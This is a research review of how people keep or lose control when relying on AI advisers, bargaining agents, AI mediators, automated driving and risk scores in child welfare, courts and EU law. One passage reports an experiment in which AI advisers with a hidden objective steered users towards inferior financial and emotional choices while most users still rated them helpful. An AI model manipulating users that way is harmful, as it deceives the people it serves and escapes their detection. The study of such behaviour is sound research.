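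In a final study, people made the two-box choice over five rounds and saw the results. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, more of them gradually did so, but about 31% still took only Box B in the last round. Across the whole study, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people's choices moved towards its predictions, which never changed. Similarly, some job applicants may drop out of a selection process if they learn that software predicts they will, and the prediction would then look accurate to the employer.

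### Reasonable reliance and loss of control

Following a better adviser is often sensible. In the trial of analysts, 50 participants used the agent and 11 chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. The 11 had selected themselves, so differences in skill might explain part of the gap. Still, an analyst who let the agent correct their code probably gained accuracy and lost nothing they cared about.

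The same analyst gained no accuracy by adopting the agent's preference on how to weight farms, because the choice depended on what the cooperative valued and neither option was more correct. Knowingly handing over the choice, to save time or because it seemed unimportant, would still have been delegation. Osmani similarly distinguishes offloading work to an AI while still owning the answer from letting the AI's output become one's own with nothing left to check.

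Whether people keep control when they rely on advice depends largely on what would happen if the advice got worse. Suppose the recruiter follows a ranking because her employer tested it and found that it picks better staff than she does. She still controls how she hires if she would learn of a drop in its quality and then stop using it. If she would keep using it anyway, her good results depend on the supplier.

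People may not notice when an AI adviser changes their preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Asking users whether they are satisfied would therefore be a poor way to detect bad advice. *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds* describes a German experiment with 3,700 people, which found that AI could help investors choose a better fund or lead them to a worse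 one.

Professionals do not always defer too much to AI. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally informative rapid test did. If the two sources really were equally good, the doctors were ignoring useful evidence. Resisting the AI advice kept the decision in their hands, but it could have made their patients worse off.

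Reliance can also weaken people's ability to take back control later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, some of whom were given AI help with arithmetic or reading comprehension. After about ten minutes, those who lost access to the AI performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This does not establish a lasting loss of skill, since people might recover quickly once used to working alone again. If the effect built up over months of use, the recruiter might still have the right to reject the ranking but find it harder to judge applicants without it.

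### Remedies for excessive deference

In the 2010s, many researchers worried more that people would reject good algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to forecast students' test scores accurately, using either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, and participants liked being able to move a forecast by two percentiles about as much as by ten.

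Letting people modify forecasts slightly worked well for those who ignored useful forecasts, but it could make excessive deference worse. A recruiter who may move each applicant up or down two places might feel more comfortable with a ranking that still excludes the same 190 people. People may also defer when they have full power to change the result. The analysts in the 2026 trial could overrule their agent on every choice, but they went along with it 86% of the time.

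Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people reflect on an AI's suggestions. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which gives companies a reason not to use them. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not.

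Later results support some of these ideas more than others. The agent had less influence on analysts who had already taken a side, which is consistent with the case for asking people to decide first, although the trial did not assign anyone to do so. Showing advice only on request looks less promising, because Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen.

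They also tested paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones. Participants then sought and followed the AI's advice less and answered more accurately. They also admitted ignorance more often, but still far less often than people without AI. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, incentives and feedback also did not eliminate cognitive surrender. An employer would find such incentives hard to copy because it seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have done well. Incentives for accuracy also cannot help people choose between two defensible options.

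Expertise has a similar limit. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and closely checked the agent's work, but they finished less. Their knowledge helped them find mistakes, but it may help less when the agent has only favoured one reasonable option over another. This could be why expertise offered no clear protection in the coin-flip trial.

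People can also settle the important choices before handing the work to an AI. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this on an AI model, GLM-5.2, without human participants. The model's conclusions about whether an exposure affected disease differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the question's framing fitted its prior expectations. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions named the quantity to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified which measurements came after the exposure. Clear instructions reduced the model's discretion but left much of it in place, and writing them requires users to know in advance which choices will matter.

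Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that, for judgement calls, agents should give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also advise organisations to decide which choices need a person's independent judgement and to allow time for it. Researchers could test these proposals by repeating the coin-flip trial with some agents that argue for one side and others that present both. A good remedy would reduce the 72-point effect while leaving people just as willing to let the agent correct their code.

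## Experiments in which AI mediates, negotiates or steers between people

An AI system has a coordinating role when it shapes how the actions of many people fit together, for example by bargaining for them, drafting their joint statement or steering their cars past one another. Such a system changes how people treat each other, whereas an analyst who follows an AI agent's advice changes only one report. Researchers who test coordinating roles need to measure effects on both the group and each person, because a system can help one while harming the other.

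### Advisers, coaches and delegates in a trading game

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A good swap left both traders better off, so the researchers could score each group by the share of the largest possible total gain it achieved.

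Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three players in a game had the same form of help, and each could play any turn without it.

| Form of help | What the AI did | What players could override | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move | The whole suggestion | 44% | +0.6 points |
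| Coach | Commented on a move the player had drafted | The whole comment | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Made the move | Nothing, once they had handed over the turn | 19% | +8.4 points |

The other 21% of players preferred no AI. The last column compares each form of help with human-only groups from an earlier study, which achieved 53.7% of the possible gain. Players clearly preferred the adviser, but the delegate's advantage is less certain. It was statistically significant before correction for testing three forms of help (p = 0.033), but not after (p = 0.10).

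Many players liked the adviser because they could overrule it. "I also like that I still have full control," one wrote. This preference was reasonable because the instructions deliberately left out the fact that the AI bargained better than most people.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's larger gains to a "human filter" on the adviser's and coach's suggestions. The delegate's offers reached the other players unaltered, but players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach.

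Their own figures suggest that such editing explains little of the difference. Players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers in adviser games (158) as in delegate games (160), and these trades created nearly the same value (3.20 and 3.29 per trade). Offers that people made without AI led to 157 trades worth 2.68 each in adviser games and 186 trades worth 3.11 each in delegate games, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of the difference in total value. The delegates' offers may have improved the trades available to everyone, or the best bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers when the alternative was to give up control. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

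People bargaining for themselves often propose equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such offers help to establish trust, and that delegates could weaken cooperation over time by not making them. The experiment did not measure trust, and a nine-turn game between strangers leaves little time for trust to benefit the players. The scores therefore include what the delegates gained but not any loss of goodwill they may have caused.

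### The cost of sending an AI

Players in the chip game did not know which moves came from an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested what happens when people think they know which players are AI. Their analysis covered 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three over ten rounds. In each round the group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a division without the third. People made every decision, but some were labelled as AI on their opponents' screens. Players could not see their own labels.

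In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled as human. They were included in the final agreement slightly less often (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the gap came from the smaller shares they received when they were included. Telling players that the AI represented a person made little difference. The gap was £0.148 a round when the AI was described as representing a person and £0.160 when it was described as independent, though the true difference between the two conditions could be somewhat larger.

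An applicant who sent an AI agent to negotiate a salary might therefore get a worse offer even if the agent bargained perfectly. The delegates' advantage in the chip game might also shrink if the other players knew about them. Requiring negotiations to include people represented by AI would not solve the problem, because Godazgar and colleagues found a gap even in deals that all three players accepted.

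### Markets in which agents trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put AI agents on both sides of real sales. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how. Their agents, with $100 each to spend, then chose items, haggled and closed deals in an office marketplace. The employees could not step in or approve a deal, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and on average the employees rated the deals as fair.

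Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Because the buyer pays what the seller receives, these differences moved money between employees without making the group richer. Employees did not haggle for themselves in any of the markets, so the experiment cannot show whether agents increased the total benefit from trade.

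The employees with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Fairness ratings averaged 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

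Instructions were the employees' main means of control, but telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the seller's asking price. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the choice of model clearly mattered, and the employees had no say in it.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to exchange and spent about five minutes talking to Claude about their tastes. They also ranked ten books, and the rankings made by the agents trading for them agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, rather than because they traded badly. A stronger negotiator would not solve this problem, but letting agents check with their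 owners before closing a deal might.

### The Habermas Machine

People deciding a public question together need a position they can share, unlike traders, who can make a deal while wanting different things. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, which tested an AI mediator that drafts such positions. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

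Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members communicated only through the system, in three steps:

1. **Generate.** Each member privately wrote a short opinion. A language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
2. **Rank.** A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predictions in a simulated election with equal votes. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves to choose a winner.
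3. **Critique.** Members privately criticised the winning statement. The system wrote new drafts in response, members ranked those, and finally they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Members could vote against a draft and critique it, but they could not write one themselves. They preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, they ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that did not. The critiques therefore gave members some control over the text.

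Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. They picked one member of each group at random, trained them to write group statements and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs in a comparison that did not include the critique step. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference between the two in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

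Groups also became less divided. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Those groups had no discussion either, so the result does not show that AI mediation works better than conversation. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests the procedure may matter more than who runs it.

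Critics object that whoever drafts the statement sets the terms of the agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two 2025 versions of this objection. Palomo Hernández argues that a system's goal, training data and way of combining preferences all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* adds that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

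Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, but their opinions had a weight of 36% in the revised statements. They also found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion. However, these tests placed every statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with a set question, so a draft could be fair to both sides and still leave out a third option. A member could raise that option in a critique, but the others would hear about it only if the next draft included it. The group has the final vote but, like the recruiter with her ten applicants, does not draw up the list it chooses from.

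In an AI-mediated virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. People may simply have found the arguments convincing. But if one AI system mediated for a whole country, a slight slant in it would push every group in the same direction, whereas the biases of many human mediators might partly cancel out.

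In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues suggest that statements could also set out what a group disagrees about, which a vote or negotiation could then settle. This partly answers Volpe's objection, though the AI would still choose how to describe the disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) focuses more on people's limited time to read, write and return to a discussion, and proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. The representatives would have to predict the critiques that people now write themselves. The agents in Project Swap struggled to predict which of two books someone would prefer, and political objections are probably harder to predict.

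### When drivers stop taking turns

People often coordinate without a mediator by watching what others do. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet to test how automation affects this coordination. Each pair drove towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds and earned more for arriving sooner. A car that left the road to give way lost 75% of its speed.

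Let *b* be the value of a clear run and *c* the loss from giving way. If only one driver gives way, that driver gets *b* − *c* and the other gets *b*. If neither does, they crash and get nothing. Drivers who take turns giving way average *b* − *c*/2 each, which is more than the *b* − *c* they would each get if both always gave way.

Some cars had autosteering, which made both cars swerve at the last moment if neither driver had. Each driver then got *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If *c*\* is less than *c*, a driver does better by going straight, whatever the other does. Other cars had autobraking, which stopped the car once but left the drivers to decide who would go first. Drivers could still steer and change speed but could not turn the assistance off. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank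 you!"

The table shows how often drivers took turns giving way, as a share of rounds.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Autosteering removed both the need to negotiate and the time to do it. Drivers approached faster, sent fewer messages and often passed each other before a message could arrive. They gave up reciprocity but earned more money. With messages available, they earned $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 without assistance, and they earned more than even the pairs who successfully took turns.

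The results for cars with both systems are more concerning. Their automatic swerve cost more than a voluntary one, so pairs could have earned the most by taking turns, but they rarely did. Drivers' losses also went beyond earnings, because they were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, however much they earned.

When Shirado and colleagues switched off autosteering after five rounds, drivers did not start giving way significantly more often. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect persists. But the 15 pairs had never driven together without assistance, so the result shows only that they did not develop a habit of giving way in five rounds, not that they had lost one.

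In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones in an experiment with 240 people. Drivers communicated and reciprocated more in the physical setting, but autosteering made them more self-centred, and this effect was larger.

### How slightly random bots helped groups

Automated systems can also help people adjust to one another. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people for a game played in networks of 20. Each player chose one of three colours, and the group won when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours, so groups often got stuck with a conflict that nobody could fix with a locally sensible move.

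In some groups, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three people. The bots controlled only their own colours, and the human players could change theirs at any time. Bots that chose at random 10% of the time and had the most neighbours cut the median solution time from 232 to 103 seconds. Completely predictable bots, more random bots and bots in other positions brought no clear benefit. The size of the improvement is uncertain because only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly helped, and only 20 groups tried it. In a further experiment with 340 people, the benefits were similar when players knew about the bots.

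The random moves got groups out of dead ends, partly by prompting the bots' neighbours to try other colours, which helped people who had no direct contact with a bot. The bots gave people more to respond to, whereas autosteering left them little reason to respond. The games also differed in that everyone in the colour game wanted the same result, so success did not depend on anyone making a sacrifice and trusting others to return it.

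The Habermas Machine also let group members respond to one another, because it used their objections to revise its draft, but members saw each other's objections only in the AI's words. An AI that bargains on someone's behalf may show other players better trades, but they can no longer tell from its offers whether that person is generous or likely to return a favour.

### What short games leave out about institutions

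Most participants were strangers who followed fixed rules for about an hour. Even the virtual citizens' assembly met only three times, and it had no expert witnesses. In a lasting institution, people can build reputations, punish those who break agreements, change the rules or replace a mediator they distrust. Shirado and Christakis say future experiments should add features such as policing, sanctions and norms.

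Because the experiments lack these features, they may underestimate how much control people could have. A town council could dismiss an AI mediator whose drafts it found biased, and drivers directed by a platform's software might organise against its rules, but a participant in an experiment can only leave. The experiments may also make mediation look safer than it would be in politics. The participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had little reason to manipulate it, whereas a party or company with a stake in a real decision might submit thousands of slanted opinions.

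The employees in Anthropic's experiment knew one another, and one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted his colleagues to think he was nice. Anthropic recorded prices and satisfaction, but not whether the deals affected how colleagues treated each other afterwards. Finding that out would require following the same people for months and comparing groups that can change or dismiss their agents with groups that cannot.

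## Field studies and court rulings on human review of algorithmic decisions

Social workers and judges who use risk scores have training, caseloads and legal duties to the people concerned, which participants in experiments mostly lack. Field studies examine how these officials respond to algorithmic advice. Courts decide whether an official is involved enough for the decision to count legally as a human one.

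### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the family again. Workers see a single score from 1 to 20. If any child's estimated risk of removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

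For a time, a technical fault made the child welfare screening tool misread some of its inputs, often as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did. This is a natural experiment, in which an accident or a change of policy creates a comparison that researchers did not arrange. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores about real children would have been unethical.

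Workers overrode 34% of the tool's mandatory labels by not investigating the family. When the label was a mistake, they overrode 43%. They dealt better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county opened cases for more than half of the families with understated scores and 15% of the others.

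The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different families. They investigated 71% of families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before the tool.

These results show that workers often made a sound decision despite a wrong score, but not that they noticed the score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they may have reached their own view without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that the workers did not detect it. Most of the errors were also small. Workers still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, although they would have investigated some of those families anyway.

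### Overrides and racial disparities

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's workers had reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. The county then sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis. The table gives the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The figures cover reports that workers were free to investigate or not. The last row shows a simulation in which the county investigates every child the tool rates as high-risk.

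| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions were much less racially unequal than the tool's would have been. But the racial gap was almost as large as before the tool was introduced, so workers may have continued much as before, without recognising bias in particular scores. In the simulation, relying on the tool alone also led to more investigations of children of both races, which can widen a gap measured in percentage points. This does not explain the whole difference, because under the tool alone Black children would have been investigated at 1.36 times the rate for white children, compared with 1.16 times when workers used the tool.

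A smaller gap does not show that workers investigated the right families. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% against 46.5%). In the new analysis, the tool alone was less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is better. Accuracy is hard to measure because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

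### Judges with risk scores

Judges in the United States have often departed from algorithmic recommendations too, but it is harder to say whether they were correcting mistakes.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. Defendants who scored below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were similar except for the recommendation. Defendants just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

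Changing the recommendation shifted the judges' decisions by 6 points, compared with 72 points in the trial of analysts whose AI agent argued for a side chosen by a coin flip. The judges could draw on professional norms about sentencing, whereas many of the analysts had no opinion before they saw the agent's recommendation. However, the Virginia figure applies only to defendants near the cut-off, and judges might respond more to a very high or very low score.

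Judges followed fewer than half of the tool's recommendations for alternatives to incarceration, partly because they and the tool treated age differently. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Simulations suggest that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

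The scores did not reduce incarceration overall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use them less over time. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. A judge who overrode the score to spare a 19-year-old may have understood it and rejected its purpose. Counting that override as an error would assume that preventing crime is the only aim of a sentence.

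Judges were also more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the tool.

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame if someone they treated leniently reoffended. If so, the tool gave some judges more freedom to impose the lenient sentences they already wanted to give.

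A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested risk scores at the hearing where a judge decides whether to release someone who has just been arrested. Court staff gave the judge a report from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The judge released 705 of 948 people (74.4%) without requiring cash bail when the report was available, and 705 of 943 (74.8%) when it was not.

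The totals could be similar because opposite changes cancelled out. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the report made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. A judge who sees reports in half of all cases may also learn from them and decide the other half differently, which would make the report's effect look smaller. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai 2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate.

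These results are fairly typical of courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When a score helps without being followed

A newer trial suggests that an algorithm can improve officials' decisions even if they don't follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026; not the hiring study with a similar title) tested a risk tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. The researchers randomly chose which families' scores, from 1 to 20, a team could see. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

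Children whose families were in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about three fewer for every 100 children. That result alone is uncertain (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046), and all six moved in the same direction. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence of a benefit, though the size of the benefit could be quite different from the estimate.

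Teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families than teams without the tool, or investigate high-scoring families more often. The children they decided not to investigate came to somewhat less harm afterwards than those the other teams decided not to investigate. The investigators they sent also found injuries more often.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. Notes from the meetings support this. Teams with the tool were more likely to mention family structure and timing, such as whether a problem was new, by about four percentage points each. The benefits came mainly in complex cases.

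The tool changed which families the workers investigated while leaving the judgement to them. A researcher who measured only how often the teams' decisions agreed with the score would have missed this and concluded that the tool did nothing. In simulations, the workers using the tool also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, although the law did not allow the researchers to test automatic decisions on real families.

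Agreement can mislead in the other direction too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied admissions officers at a selective American university as they considered 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the chance of admission. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which model's score to display. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average.

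Showing the officers an applicant's higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, probably because the strengths that raised their scores often impressed the officers too.

The trial was large, but its estimate is imprecise. About 4% of the applicants with two different scores got in, so an effect of 0.42 percentage points is about a tenth of their chance of admission, and the data are compatible with an effect more than twice as large. The trial also compared one score with another, so it cannot show how the officers would have decided without a score. Still, it gives little support to the fear that an arbitrary choice between two models decides who gets in.

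The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university did not use the score to remove any applicants. The recruiter choosing from a list of ten is in a weaker position, even if she judges those ten independently.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the results. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.

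Reviewing algorithmic decisions is difficult because an agency usually adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong. Explaining the algorithm's recommendations does not reliably help, since some studies found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green cites police in London who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

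According to Green, ineffective oversight can be worse than none because it makes a poor tool seem acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then tell critics that staff make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the staff take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time. This resembles the gap in responsibility that the philosophers' tracing condition is meant to prevent.

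Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score that may not change any sentences cannot improve them, which leaves no reason to use it.

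The objection succeeds against that part of the court's reasoning, but it does not show that an official must either follow a score or get nothing from it. The Colorado teams made different and apparently better decisions with the tool, even though they did not investigate high-scoring families more often.

The child-welfare studies are also the best evidence against Green's broader claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but considers it an exception. Several conditions may explain why those workers did better than the London police:

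- **Independent information.** Allegheny's workers heard the call and could check the records behind the score. A police officer comparing two faces has little to go on that the software lacks.
- **Earlier experience.** The workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.
- **A real power to disagree.** Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override some labels, but they obtained it often enough to reject a third of them. In Colorado, the whole team had to agree on a decision, so no worker had to challenge the score alone.

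None of the studies varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which mattered most. Independent information cannot be enough by itself, because judges also know things that a risk score leaves out, and some have still used their discretion in ways that seem unjust. Lee and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

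Green therefore goes too far in treating effective oversight as almost impossible, but is right that requiring a human reviewer does not create the conditions for it. Green would make agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that there is evidence staff can oversee it. The public could then review and approve the plan. The Colorado trial is a good model for producing such evidence. It also shows a problem with requiring the evidence in advance, since an agency may be unable to learn how its staff will use a tool until they use it on real cases. A limited trial, with permission to continue only if it succeeds, could solve that problem.

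### When European law treats a decision as automated

In European law, people's rights over an algorithmic decision depend partly on how much a human was involved in making it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

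The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result without looking at it. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information. By this standard, the recruiter probably decides whom to hire from her list of ten. But if the software sent rejections to the other 190 applicants without anyone reviewing them, it is much harder to say that a person decided to reject those applicants.

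The right to human intervention is also a limited remedy. Green points out that people usually have to ask for a review after the decision has harmed them, and many do not know they can. Platform workers have relied on Article 22 in lawsuits, but bringing such a case takes time, money and some idea of what the software did.

#### SCHUFA and decisions made by a score

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected another argument for avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts, had argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The case involved a person who was refused a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the company gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy.

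The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there might be nobody to answer for the score, because SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything and the lender, which made the decision, would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If employers almost always reject applicants who get a low score from a supplier's software, the supplier may legally be making the decision, even though a recruiter signs the rejection. The ruling concerned credit, so courts would still have to decide how far it extends to other fields.

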